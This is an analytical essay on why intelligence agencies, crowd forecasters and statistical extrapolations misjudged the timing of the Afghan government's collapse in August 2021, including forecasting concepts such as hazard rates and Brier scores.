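# Why Quantitative Forecasting Failed to Anticipate the 2021 Collapse of the Afghan State

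## The fall of the Afghan government and what forecasting it involved

The Afghan government collapsed on 15 August 2021, when President Ashraf Ghani fled and Taliban fighters entered the presidential palace. The United States and its allies had built up that government after driving the Taliban from power in 2001. At the start of August, the Taliban held none of the country's 34 provincial capitals. Soldiers, diplomats, intelligence analysts and academics had spent years estimating how long the government could last without American troops, and they had a great deal of numerical data. Many expected it to lose, but very few expected it to lose within days, while American troops were still in the country.

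### The two sides

The Afghan National Defense and Security Forces (ANDSF) comprised the government's army, air force and police. On paper, the force was large and well equipped. Washington allocated nearly $90 billion to it over two decades and supplied more than 600,000 weapons, 80,000 vehicles and 300 aircraft, according to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the American watchdog for this spending. In 2009 President Barack Obama agreed to raise the force's authorised strength to 352,000. Auditors spent years trying to establish how many of those soldiers and police existed, but in July 2021 the American broadcaster VOA still described the ANDSF as more than 300,000 strong, and the Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, told reporters that "they have the advantage". Kirby added that the outcome would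 depend on the Afghans' ability and willingness to use that advantage, which troop counts could not measure.

The ANDSF's strength on paper also left out American support. US aircraft carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019, the most since at least 2009. Foreign contractors kept Afghan aircraft and vehicles running, and planners did not expect the Afghan air force to manage alone before 2030. Forecasters had to estimate how the ANDSF would fight without American help, but they had little direct evidence because its battle record depended on that help.

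The Taliban, an Islamist movement, ruled most of Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001 and then fought the new government and its foreign allies for twenty years.

### From Doha to Kabul

On 29 February 2020 the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha, Qatar. The Afghan government took no part. Kelly Craft, the US ambassador to the United Nations, sent the full text to the Security Council in her *Letter dated 6 March 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020). The United States agreed to cut its troops from about 13,000, a figure given in the Associated Press's *Read the full U.S.-Taliban peace deal* (2020), to 8,600 within 135 days. It also agreed to remove the rest of its personnel, including trainers and contractors, within 14 months. The Taliban promised to keep al-Qaeda and other groups from using Afghan soil against the United States and its allies, and to open talks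 with other Afghans. A permanent ceasefire was only an agenda item for those talks, and the published text did not require the Taliban to stop attacking the government.

SIGAR's *Report to the United States Congress* (2021) records that in every three-month period after the US-Taliban deal was signed, the US military counted significantly more insurgent attacks than in the same months a year earlier. By September 2020, some 5,000 Taliban prisoners had gone free under the deal, in exchange for 1,000 prisoners held by the Taliban.

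President Joe Biden announced on 14 April 2021 that all American troops and contractors would leave Afghanistan by 11 September. A Taliban offensive began slowly in May and sped up in June. Government troops fought in some districts and fled or surrendered in others, sometimes after private negotiations. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, told Congress on 23 June that the Taliban held 81 district centres. The Americans left Bagram, their main air base, on 2 July. On 21 July Milley said the Taliban held about half of the 419 district centres. The government still held all 34 provincial capitals, though Taliban forces were pressing on 17 of them.

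At the end of July the Taliban attacked the airports of Kandahar and Herat, two of the largest cities. On 1 August Ghani presented a plan to turn the security situation around within six months. On 6 August the Taliban took their first provincial capital, that of Nimroz in the south-west, and within ten days they held 33 of the 34 provinces. By the time they reached Kabul on 15 August, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved. The seventh, in Helmand, kept fighting for two days after Ghani fled, until it was told to stop. The last American soldier flew out of Kabul on 30 August, 15 days after the government fell (SIGAR, 2021). The last province, Panjshir, held out until 6 September.

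### Whether, when and how

People who say forecasting failed in Afghanistan may mean that nobody foresaw the state's fall, that nobody got the date right, or that nobody understood how it would happen. The forecasting record is very different for each.

Many people correctly predicted that the Afghan state would fall. General Joseph Dunford, then the commander of NATO forces in Afghanistan, told a Senate committee in 2014 that the Afghan forces would deteriorate once the coalition left, and that "the only debate is the pace of that deterioration." In its later review of the withdrawal, quoted in JURIST's *US State Department releases report on US withdrawal from Afghanistan* (2023), the State Department wrote that many observers had long predicted a collapse, "but estimates as to how long this might take varied." These predictions deserve only moderate credit, because a prediction with no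 date is very hard to get wrong and the reviewers did not count the observers who had predicted the opposite.

The date was much harder, and the figures available in mid-July show why. The Long War Journal, an online publication that mapped the fighting, counted 73 districts under Taliban control on 14 April, 157 on 29 June, 204 on 9 July and 221 on 15 July, out of 407. Suppose that an analyst on 15 July had simply extended the trend until the Taliban held everything. The answer depends on which stretch of the trend the analyst picks:

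| Period in 2021 | Districts gained | Gain per day | Taliban hold all 407 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April to 29 June | 84 | 1.1 | late December |
| 29 June to 9 July | 47 | 4.7 | late August |
| 9 to 15 July | 17 | 2.8 | mid-September |

The middle row is close to what happened, but nobody had a good reason to choose it at the time. The newest data pointed to a slowdown. Milley was telling reporters that the ANDSF was pulling back to defend the cities, so the remaining districts were presumably better defended. The counts were also uncertain because the trackers relied on press reports, local contacts and the Taliban's own announcements, and because government troops retook some districts.

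The timing of the collapse depended on how the state would fall. When an army is losing a war of attrition, it gives up ground at a rate that depends on its losses and supplies, so a trend line may be a fair guide. But if units surrender because their neighbours have surrendered, an army can hold for months and then disappear in a week. On 29 June General Austin Miller, the last commander of the NATO mission, said that "a civil war path is visualizable". A civil war requires both sides to fight, but several of the northern capitals fell with little or no fighting, even though the region had a reputation for exceptionally strong resistance to the Taliban. Much of the error about the date probably came from an error about the process, since anyone who pictured sieges and front lines would naturally have thought in months or years.

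### The terms of forecasting

A checkable forecast gives the probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date, such as a 70% chance that the Taliban will control Kabul by 31 December 2021. Its horizon is the time from the day it is made to that date, which is 183 days for a forecast made on 1 July.

A conditional forecast applies only if a specified event happens first. An example is a 60% chance that the government falls within a year of the last American soldier's departure. Many estimates about Afghanistan had roughly this form, but the government fell before the last soldier had left. Strictly, such a forecast is void and cannot be scored, but in a looser sense it was badly wrong, because its author plainly expected the government to outlast the withdrawal.

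The base rate of an event is how often it has happened in comparable past cases. When the Taliban seized Kunduz in 2015, it was the first provincial capital to fall since the start of the war, so the base rate was then one capital in 14 years. A forecast for August 2021 based on that rate would have been badly wrong, because the United States sent special forces and aircraft to retake the lost ground in 2015 but was leaving in 2021. The hard part of using base rates is deciding which past cases are comparable, and the war itself included no earlier case of the government losing its foreign protector.

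The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. A government with a hazard rate of 10% a month has a 53% chance of surviving for six months (0.9⁶), if the rate stays constant. In Afghanistan the rate evidently changed. No provincial capital fell from April to the end of July, and then 33 provinces fell in ten days. A forecaster therefore needed to judge what could make the hazard rate jump, which could not be learned from past monthly averages.

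Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten events a 70% chance, about seven should happen. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, so the fall of Kabul cannot by itself prove that someone who gave it a 10% chance was a bad forecaster.

The Brier score grades forecasts one at a time, and an average over many of them grades the forecaster. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

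Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. An analyst who on 1 July 2021 gave a 90% chance of a Taliban takeover within two years and a 5% chance of one by the end of August would score 0.01 on the first question and 0.90 on the second, even though both forecasts came from the same beliefs about the war. Judgments about who foresaw the collapse therefore depend heavily on which question is being scored.

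### What the numbers measured

Forecasters also need data about the thing they are forecasting, but most of the data on the ANDSF covered inputs and outputs rather than outcomes. Evaluators of aid and military programmes use input metrics to track what a programme spends or supplies, such as the $88.61 billion that Congress had appropriated for Afghan security by June 2021. Output metrics track what the programme produces. In 2005, the US military reported 34,000 "trained" Afghan police officers, but only 3,900 of them had taken the basic eight-week course, and the rest had attended a two-week course. Outcome metrics track what the programme achieves, and for an army the obvious measure is the ground it can hold.

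The NATO mission assessed who controlled each district until October 2018, and its last published figures put 50 of 407 under insurgent control or influence. By March 2019 the mission had told SIGAR that it no longer produced the assessment, which it considered "of limited decision-making value" to its commander. Even this assessment showed only what Afghan forces held with American air support. The database of insurgent attacks closed on 31 May 2021, just before the Taliban offensive accelerated. In its 2023 inquiry, SIGAR concluded that since 2005 the US military had relied primarily on measures of inputs and outputs, and that these had masked poor leadership and corruption.

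Such measures can become less reliable when they are used as targets, a problem known as Goodhart's law. People who must reach a number find the easiest way to reach it, and the number stops indicating what it once did. The growth of the ANDSF is consistent with this. In 2006 senior American officials told the Afghan government that they would withhold funding unless it agreed to expand the police from 60,000 officers to 82,000. In 2007, as the army grew too, basic training for its recruits fell from 14 weeks to 10. A soldier on the rolls was therefore weaker evidence of a capable army in 2008 than in 2006. The push for numbers may not fully explain the shorter training, since the war in Iraq had also taken away the active-duty American units that trained recruits. An analyst using headcount to compare the two armies would still have counted the extra recruits as a gain in strength.

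### Inquiries still open

Much of the official evidence on who predicted what remains secret. The State Department released 24 of the 85 pages of its review in mid-2023 and kept the rest classified. The Pentagon and the State Department denied SIGAR access to their staff and mostly declined its requests for information. SIGAR closed in January 2026. House Republicans finished a separate investigation with a 200-page report in September 2024.

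The Pentagon panel reviewing the Afghanistan withdrawal has yet to issue its final report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth chose his spokesman, Sean Parnell, to lead it in May 2025, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Claims Hegseth’s Afghanistan Withdrawal Probe Found ‘Hidden’ Files*. In April 2026, Parnell said in *Statement from Chairman of the Afghanistan Withdrawal Special Review Panel Sean Parnell* that the panel had completed its main interviews and reviewed more than nine million documents, and he promised the final report "in the coming months". Hegseth then said it was due by the end of summer, according to Amu TV's *Hegseth says Afghanistan withdrawal report due by end of summer*. In late August, Parnell announced that classified documents had been found hidden in safes but gave no new date for the report, according to Olay (2026), *Review Panel Continues Its Mission as Pentagon Marks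 Fifth Anniversary of Abbey*. By early December 2026, the panel had published nothing further.

The Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress created in 2021 to study the entire war, has the widest remit of the inquiries. By the end of July 2026, it had conducted 381 interviews with 307 people and begun drafting its report (Afghanistan War Commission, 2026). It has most of the finished CIA assessments it requested, but still lacks some intelligence briefings, records on withdrawal planning, and the written military advice of General Miller and his superior, General Kenneth McKenzie. The CIA refused access to certain other documents, including internal studies, and offered oral briefings instead, which the commissioners called "regrettable". *A Statement From The Co-Chairs Of The Afghanistan War Commission* (Chaudhary and Jackson, 2026) announced on 27 August that Congress had extended the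 mandate by a year. The final report is now due in August 2027, and government reviewers must first decide how much of its classified material the public may read.

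## What intelligence agencies predicted in 2020 and 2021

The American government's forecasts for Afghanistan came mainly from four intelligence bodies. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wrote for the president and his advisers, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrote for the Pentagon. The State Department had its own small intelligence bureau, and the National Intelligence Council wrote longer-range analysis for the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates all the agencies. In April 2021 the Director's office publicly warned that the Afghan government would "struggle to hold the Taliban at bay" without coalition support, but gave no date. The assessments that included dates are still secret.

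Outsiders know of the agencies' assessments through leaks, testimony and official reviews. An October 2021 Wall Street Journal article, republished by Fox News, described the titles, dates and summaries of nearly two dozen assessments by the four bodies. A New York Times article, carried by the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, reported what the agencies collectively believed on the day the embassy in Kabul was told to send staff home. The White House's *U.S. Withdrawal from Afghanistan* (2023) gives the Biden administration's account of the early 2021 and May views. In a letter demanding the originals, Michael McCaul (2021), then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited two estimates that had reached the press. *US military analysis says Kabul could fall to Taliban in 90 days* (Martinez and Finnegan, 2021) reported the last American estimate. General Wayne Eyre,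 Canada's top officer, described his country's assessments to a parliamentary committee, and openparliament.ca has the transcript. The German view comes from leaked minutes of a crisis meeting, reported in English by DW's *German spies saw Kabul fall as 'rather unlikely'* (2021).

The gap in the table below is the time from 15 August 2021 to the forecast date, or to the end of the forecast period. For forecasts measured from the American withdrawal, the gap is based on an assumed withdrawal date of 11 September, the deadline Biden set in April.

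| Date | Agency | Condition | Forecast | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2020 | CIA "Red Cell" | US troops and funding gone | Ghani's government falls | No date | Fox News |
| 14 December 2020 | National Intelligence Council | Full US withdrawal | Taliban gains speed up | No date | Fox News |
| Early 2021 | US agencies collectively | Full US withdrawal | Taliban may take Kabul within a year or two | 13 to 25 months | White House |
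| 1 April 2021 | Canadian military | Western withdrawal | Taliban likely to defeat the ANDSF and take most big cities | No date | openparliament.ca |
| 27 April | US agencies collectively | None reported | Taliban takeover at least 18 months away | At least 14 months | Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette |
| Late April | DIA | Taliban busy elsewhere | ANDSF likely to hold Kabul | No date | Fox News |
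| May | US agencies collectively | US troops gone | No serious pressure on Kabul until late 2021 | 2 to 4 months | White House |
| 17 May | CIA | US withdrawal | Government falls by the end of 2021 | 4½ months | Fox News |
| 4 June | DIA | None reported | Taliban spend 12 months cutting rural areas off from Kabul | Nearly 10 months | Fox News |
| By mid-June | CIA | None reported | Prospects for a complete Taliban takeover within two years | Only the title is known | Fox News |
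| 23 June (press report) | US intelligence | US withdrawal | Government may collapse six months later | Nearly 7 months | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| 7 July | DIA | None reported | Government will hold Kabul | No date; wrong after 39 days | Fox News |
| 8 July | Canadian military | None reported | Government has six months at most | Nearly 5 months | openparliament.ca |
| 23 July | DIA, relaying Afghan leaders' fears | None reported | Government falls in September (foreign minister) or October (vice president) | 2 to 11 weeks | Fox News |
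| 8 August | General McKenzie, US Central Command | None reported | Taliban isolate Kabul within 30 days | 3 weeks | House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| By 11 August | US military analysts | None reported | Kabul isolated in 30 to 60 days; could fall in 90 | 12 weeks | Martinez and Finnegan |
| 13 August | German foreign intelligence (BND) | US troops still present | Taliban takeover of Kabul "rather unlikely" | Wrong after 2 days | DW |

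### How the estimates changed

The National Intelligence Council probably did not predict a rapid Taliban takeover in December 2020. The Journal's summary says the council "foresaw a rapid Taliban takeover but said the group's gains would accelerate" after a withdrawal, but the first "but" makes little sense unless a "not" is missing from the sentence. The Journal's reporters also concluded that none of the assessments foresaw the Taliban's sweep into Kabul, and the White House put the agencies' view a few weeks later at "within a year or two".

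Several forecasts in the table were literally correct, since a collapse in August is both "by the end of 2021" and within "six months at most". The forecasts that clearly failed were those that set a minimum: at least 18 months, no serious pressure before late 2021, and the DIA's assurances that Kabul would hold. Forecasts without probabilities leave out how likely each outcome is. The CIA's May forecast would have been correct whether the government fell the next day or on December 31, and its readers could not tell how likely the analysts thought a summer collapse was.

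The CIA's reports of May and June gave different timelines but may be compatible. In May its analysts expected the government to fall by December, and within a month they were assessing the prospects for a complete Taliban takeover within two years. A government can collapse long before its enemy controls the whole country. During the last year of the Trump administration, the CIA had described three possible outcomes of a withdrawal: a garrison state around Kabul, a country divided between the two sides, and a complete Taliban takeover. Even if the May and June reports were compatible, an official who read both would have struggled to decide which date to plan for.

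The gaps shrink over the summer, but later forecasts also had less room for error. Analysts kept shortening their estimates, but not as fast as the government was running out of time. On 27 April they gave it at least 18 months and it had 110 days, about 20% of the estimate. The CIA did better on 17 May, when the government had 39% of the time remaining until the end of the year, but the figure was 20% again for the estimate that reached the press on 23 June. On 11 August, when military analysts thought Kabul could fall in 90 days, the government had four days left, or 4% of the estimate.

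Two of the closest guesses came from inside the Afghan government, from the foreign minister and Vice President Amrullah Saleh. The DIA passed on their fears only 16 days after reporting that Kabul would hold. Both men knew the government's commanders and power brokers personally, but they had a reason to alarm the Americans.

Analysts predicted the order of events better than the date. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette article, they concluded in a historical analysis for Congress that the Taliban had learned from their conquest in the 1990s. They expected the group to take border crossings, provincial capitals and much of the north before moving on Kabul, which is roughly what happened. The agencies also warned that if the Taliban seized cities, a cascading collapse could follow quickly. At least some analysts therefore understood how the state might fall, so a mistaken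 expectation of a long siege cannot fully explain their error about the date.

### Turning the estimates into probabilities

No probability has leaked with any of these estimates, so scoring them requires an assumption about how the risk was spread over time. The simplest is a constant hazard rate. If the analysts saw an even chance of collapse within *m* days, the chance of collapse within *t* days is then:

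P = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

The June estimate was that the government "may" collapse six months after the withdrawal, which sounds more like an early possibility than a best guess. If the analysts' median was nine months after the withdrawal, it fell on 11 June 2022, 353 days after 23 June. Assuming a constant daily risk, the chance of a collapse by 15 August, 53 days after 23 June, is 1 − 2^(−53/353), or about 10%. The chance would be 13% with a median of six months and 8% with a median of twelve months, so the choice of median matters little.

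CBS News' *U.S. intelligence warned Afghan forces were increasingly fragile* (2021) gives an August forecast of collapse in 30 to 90 days. If the median was 60 days from 11 August and the daily risk was constant, the chance of a collapse by 15 August was 1 − 2^(−4/60), or about 5%. Medians of 30 and 90 days give 9% and 3%.

The Brier scores are about 0.81 for June and 0.91 for August. The August analysts score worse because only four days remained, even though they estimated almost six times as much risk per day.

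The assumption of constant risk is doubtful, and for the June forecast it probably overstates the analysts' accuracy. They counted time from the American withdrawal, presumably because they thought the government was fairly safe until then. A reader who took the forecast literally would have put the chance of a collapse by 15 August close to zero.

The agencies' own warning about cascades also conflicts with the assumption of a constant risk. Suppose that on 23 June an analyst saw a 20% chance that a string of provincial capitals would fall by mid-August, a 50% chance that Kabul would follow within days if they did, and no chance of a collapse otherwise. The overall chance of collapse is again 10%. Once the capitals fell, this analyst would have raised the estimate to 50%, while an analyst who assumed a constant risk would hardly have changed it. By 12 August the Taliban had taken at least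 nine provincial capitals. The military analysts shortened their estimate to 30 to 90 days, but an analyst who firmly believed in cascades would have given a much shorter one.

Announcing a departure date may have brought the risk of collapse forward. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, argued in CBS News' *U.S. engagement in Afghanistan* that the clock started when Biden announced the withdrawal in April, because "that's when the psychology changed for everybody". Counted from 14 April, a six-month estimate runs out in mid-October, two months after the fall instead of seven. But according to McCaul's letter, the June estimate ran from the withdrawal itself, and Morell acknowledged that he had not seen the 2021 analysis. His argument explains well why a forecast pegged to the last soldier's departure would fail, but it is a weak defence of the analysts, because they could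 have made the same point in April.

### Why the CIA and the DIA disagreed

From 2020 onward, the CIA repeatedly warned that the government could collapse after an American withdrawal. By April 2021 it was reporting that isolated highways threatened the government's hold on power. The DIA saw many of the same problems but did not reach the same conclusion. About a week after its late April report, it said the government might splinter, and on 8 June it said Afghan forces could collapse in key provinces, but both times it added that Kabul would hold.

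An official familiar with the intelligence told the Journal that the agencies differed partly because the CIA concentrated on the long-term and policy consequences of leaving, while the DIA concentrated on tactical military questions and did not explore scenarios of collapse. If so, the DIA's confidence about Kabul is weaker evidence than it seems, because analysts can correctly predict where the Taliban will attack next without knowing whether the defenders will fight.

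The Pentagon also had a stake in the assessment because it had trained the force it was judging. A senior administration official told the Journal that the DIA had "bought into some of the myths" about the Afghan military. Douglas London, who ran CIA counterterrorism in the region until 2019, wrote in *CIA’s Former Counterterrorism Chief for the Region* (Just Security, 2021) that the defence establishment was "grading their own homework".

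The quarrel was an old one. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence from 2010 to 2017, recalled in Clapper and Lester's *Afghanistan* (2021) that General David Petraeus, when he commanded the war, insisted on adding a more optimistic dissent to a national intelligence estimate. Morell remembered the military pushing back hard on every CIA assessment of the Afghan forces that he helped to lead, on the grounds that the agency's analysts were not on the ground. (How military reporting came to lean towards progress is a subject for a later section.)

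Most of these witnesses are former CIA officers defending their old employer. Clapper is a partial exception because he once ran the DIA. Some in the military also had doubts. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in April 2021 General McKenzie told senators he was concerned about "the ability of the Afghan military to hold on after ...".

The CIA's pessimism went back at least to 2012, when Obama was deciding how many troops to leave behind. Morell asked the agency's Afghanistan specialists how long Kabul would last if the United States left. Some said a year or a year and a half. Two officers who had each served twice as the CIA's station chief in Afghanistan said less than six months, and Morell took their answer to the White House. Theirs was a good guess about how fragile the state was, but it does not show that the CIA was well calibrated, because an agency that always predicts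 trouble will eventually be right, and nobody outside government can count how often the CIA's pessimistic forecasts were wrong.

Pessimistic assessments also did not always include a usable date. Two former senior Trump administration officials told the New York Times that the CIA resisted giving an exact time frame, and that its assessments could be read to mean that Afghanistan would fall quickly or that it might fall over time. This vagueness was understandable, because Trump and then Biden were still deciding how fast to withdraw the troops.

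### What the agencies could no longer see

The withdrawal took away much of the information a better forecast would have needed. American intelligence officers had worked from bases around the country, which the military began closing under Trump. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who helped manage the reduction in military intelligence from the summer of 2019 to the summer of 2020, told the Journal, "As you pull troops back, you're not able to have collectors forward." The CIA also stopped its yearly assessment of each district.

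The losses sped up after Biden's announcement. London writes that American military and intelligence personnel left Kandahar on 13 May and had left Herat, Mazar-i-Sharif, Jalalabad and Khost by the time they gave up Bagram at the start of July. These were some of the places where an observer might have noticed a garrison negotiating its surrender.

The agencies had probably never watched those garrisons closely. Clapper, who had left government by then, said he surmised that intelligence collection in Afghanistan had focused on the Taliban, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. The military advisers who worked with Afghan units were best placed to judge them. If that is right, the withdrawal removed the main source of information about the ANDSF just before its behaviour changed.

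The loss of bases can explain only part of the error. On 27 April, before the departures that London lists, the agencies already believed that a takeover was at least 18 months away. They also knew that they were losing coverage. Analysts in that position should widen their range of dates, giving more weight to both an early and a late collapse.

### How evacuation planning relied on the estimates

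The Biden administration planned to withdraw US troops quickly while keeping a large embassy open in Kabul. This plan made sense only if the Afghan government could protect the capital for some time afterwards. On 27 April the State Department ordered non-essential staff to leave the embassy, but kept it open and continued to process visas for Afghans who had worked for the United States. In July the administration began regular flights for visa applicants and decided against a mass airlift, expecting that the flights could continue after the troops left.

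The effects on the embassy are clearest in the State Department's *After Action Review on Afghanistan* (2022), which drew on more than 150 interviews. For most of the period it covers, from January 2020 to August 2021, officials believed that security in Kabul would not get much worse for at least several months. Almost until the city fell, most estimates predicted that it would hold for weeks if not months. The embassy therefore went ahead with its normal summer change of staff, and the new heads of its security and consular sections had been in Kabul for only weeks or days when the Taliban arrived. The review blamed "overly optimistic assessments", which some officials had questioned at the time. It also found that senior officials in both administrations had given too little thought to the worst case and how quickly it might come.

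According to the White House account, senior officials met on 8 August, two days after the first provincial capital fell, and unanimously advised against starting an evacuation. National security leaders reached the same conclusion the next day. On 11 August, Biden authorised the deployment of forces already waiting in the region, but he did not formally order the evacuation until 14 August, the day before the government fell.

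These choices are hard to justify even on the agencies' own estimates. If the risk was constant and the median time to collapse was 60 days, there was about a 21% chance that Kabul would fall by the end of August, before the last Americans were due to leave. The same calculation with the June estimate gives about a 15% chance of a fall by 11 September. Chances this high are reason enough for a government to prepare for a disaster, even one it thinks unlikely. Clapper similarly argued that the evacuation needed detailed planning whether Kabul had 16 days or 26.

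Planning an evacuation was a much smaller step than starting one, though, and the decision to start depended heavily on when the collapse was expected. Both reviews describe a fear that visible preparations would convince Afghans that Washington had given up on them and so trigger the collapse. The White House argued that an unnecessary evacuation order could have had the same effect. The fear was reasonable, and it makes public statements poor evidence of what the agencies believed. When Biden said on 8 July that a complete Taliban takeover was "highly unlikely", his audience included Afghan soldiers deciding whether to fight. The State Department's reviewers recommended making contingency planning routine so that it would no longer send a signal.

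The reviewers also wanted a "red team", a group whose job is to attack the assumptions behind a policy. The White House reported that some of the most accurate insights during the months of planning came from simulation exercises, in which officials acted out possible crises. It did not describe those insights or say who received them, so readers cannot check the claim. The White House is also not a neutral source. The National Security Council drafted the summary with input from Biden, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Biden review of chaotic Afghan withdrawal blames Trump*, and it suited both to blame the delays on military and intelligence assessments.

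### The dispute over "intelligence failure"

Representative Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, called the collapse an intelligence failure on the day Kabul fell. *Afghanistan's collapse* (Meek, 2021) quoted both Speier and unnamed officials who insisted that it was not one. The officials said policymakers had consistently been told in key assessments that the Taliban could take the capital within weeks.

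The agencies' defenders mostly argue that the agencies got the direction of events right. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that the agency had painted "a very sobering picture" but could not have known with mathematical precision that Ghani would flee on 15 August. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the intelligence "fundamentally accurate" about the trajectory of the takeover. His judgment carries some weight because he had read classified reports that most commentators had not. Tim Weiner, who has written a history of the CIA, told CNN (2021) that only the date of the defeat was in doubt after the Doha agreement, and that Ghani's unforeseen flight determined that date.

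The record supports the agencies on the direction of events, and the CIA deserves more of the credit than the DIA. Ghani's departure partly explains their error about timing. Negotiators were working on an interim government when he left, and the State Department's reviewers thought his departure brought on the final collapse, so no analyst could have been expected to predict the exact day. But the Taliban had already overrun most of the country by then, so his departure cannot account for an error of several months.

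Nobody has produced a document in which an agency forecast a collapse before the Americans left. General Milley said after the fall that nothing he had seen pointed to a collapse in 11 days. He said the agencies had described three scenarios: a rapid collapse, a civil war and a negotiated settlement. Their estimates for a "rapid collapse" ranged from weeks to years after the American departure. A congressional official told CBS News that the actual timeline was always within the range of possibilities, "albeit at the far end". A range of weeks to years is very hard to get wrong and is of very little use to planners.

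London makes the strongest claim in the agencies' favor, that they had projected a collapse "within days" under the circumstances that actually arose. According to London, the estimates that later sounded inconsistent assumed different conditions. The government would probably survive for one or two years if about 5,000 American troops and most of the bases remained, but it could dissolve in days if the United States kept only an embassy in Kabul. Conditional forecasts are supposed to differ in this way, and this explanation would reconcile much of the conflicting testimony. But by July the United States had almost reached the embassy-only case, and somebody needed to tell the president that the shortest estimate now applied. The known assessments from that month contain no such message. London had left the CIA in 2019 and was describing earlier projections, so the agencies may have lost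 or revised them by 2021.

In July 2021 the CIA reported that the government had lost control of the roads into Kabul and that its survival was in serious jeopardy. But a senior administration official told the New York Times that even then the agencies never clearly predicted an imminent takeover, and that a week before the fall their overall view was that a takeover was not yet inevitable. Bill Roggio, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish research group, said that individual analysts at several agencies had foreseen a rapid takeover but that their view "didn't make it to the top". If he is right, the agencies failed partly because of how they combined their analysts' opinions. However, Roggio did not name the analysts, and after an event like this many people wrongly remember having expected it.

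Michael Vickers, a former under secretary of defense for intelligence, put more of the blame on the people who received the forecasts. He argued in the CBS News discussion that no agency can announce that a capital will fall in ten days, but that an estimate that shrinks from six months to 30 days is "a big red light blinking". His argument is persuasive for August but less so for the spring, when the administration made its main decisions. The agencies' collective estimate was then still a year or more, so policymakers who relied on it were badly misinformed.

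The leaked summaries are not enough to determine how wrong the analysts were. The Journal's reporters saw titles, dates and summaries for only a portion of what the agencies wrote. A summary may omit the probability, the alternative scenarios or a dissent, and in the National Intelligence Council's case a single missing word may have reversed the meaning. The officials who talked to reporters in August 2021 were also blaming one another, and they chose what to disclose. Even a complete set of papers would not include what briefers told the president in person.

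The Afghanistan War Commission is in a better position to judge. It has most of the CIA's finished assessments, assessments by the State Department's intelligence bureau from throughout the war, and White House records of Biden's deliberations during the withdrawal. The most useful thing it could publish about forecasting is any probability an agency gave before August 2021 that the Afghan state would collapse while American troops were still in the country.

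## Crowd forecasts, statistical models and scored comparisons of the two armies

Any probabilities that the intelligence agencies put on the fall of Kabul are still secret, but several groups of outsiders published theirs before the city fell. They attached percentages to precisely worded events, and on the main forecasting websites they could revise them daily and were scored once the outcome was known. The outsiders had no access to secret reports, but they also hadn't built the Afghan army and had no need to defend it. If loyalty to the Afghan programme was the main reason that official estimates overstated how long the government would last, the outsiders should have done much better than the Pentagon. They mostly did not predict the speed of the collapse much better, and their timelines resemble the "months and years" that The Daily Beast's *U.S. Intel Agencies’ Kabul Collapse Forecasts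 Were All Over the Place* attributed to four government agencies.

### The superforecasters' 6%

Superforecasters are people who finished at the top of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the research programme that identified them. In June 2021 a group of superforecasters started a newsletter, and in July they published a forecast on Kabul. According to a November 2021 remark on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced in Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Kabul*, they gave the city "a 6% chance of falling before September". The remark doesn't give the day of the forecast or define "falling" exactly, so any calculation based on it has to assume a date.

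We Are Not Saved (2021), a podcast sceptical of Tetlock's work, charged that September that superforecasters had either made no prediction about the Afghan government's survival or had made a bad one and "buried" it. They did make a prediction. The charge that they buried it is a little unfair, since a blogger could still cite the forecast two months later, but the group does seem to have stopped publishing after it.

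Chivers (2021) described how, that summer, six anonymous superforecasters, possibly the same group, estimated the risk of a war over Taiwan. They started from a base rate. China had not invaded Taiwan in about 70 years, and if the chance of invasion in each five-year period had been above one half, the odds of that would have been about one in 16,000. They then adjusted for what had changed, such as China's growing military strength. Their estimates ranged from 8% to 23%, with a median of 14%.

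This method easily produces a low probability of collapse for Kabul. The obvious precedent was the Afghan government that the Soviet Union left behind in 1989, which lasted a little over three years. One collapse in about 19 two-month periods gives a base rate of about 5% for any two months, close to the superforecasters' figure. Nobody knows whether the forecasters used this precedent, and one case is weak evidence for any rate. The adjustment mattered more than the base rate, because by mid-July the Taliban had taken about 150 districts in three months. A forecaster who moved only from 5% to 6% would have given that offensive almost no weight.

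The forecast was also slightly more optimistic than the American intelligence estimate reported in the press in June. If the superforecasters published on 15 July and assumed a constant daily risk, a 6% chance of collapse over the 48 days to the end of August implies an even chance of collapse within about a year and a half. The June estimate gives a chance of about 10% over the same 48 days, using the previous section's assumption that the median time to collapse was nine months after the withdrawal.

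### What the forecasting websites recorded

The website Metaculus combines volunteers' forecasts into a "community prediction". On 5 July 2021 it opened the question *Will the Taliban capture the Presidential Palace in Kabul by 2026-09-11?* (2021), and 163 people took part. The last community prediction was 99%, but this is not evidence of foresight, because forecasters could keep raising their estimates while the Taliban approached the city.

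Around the time of the collapse, the political scientist Richard Hanania wrote in *Collection of Afghanistan Content* that two weeks earlier the Metaculus forecast for a Taliban victory by 2026 had been 55%, while his own had been 70–80%.

The website's own scoring provides a check on the 55%. Metaculus' baseline score for an event that happens is:

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

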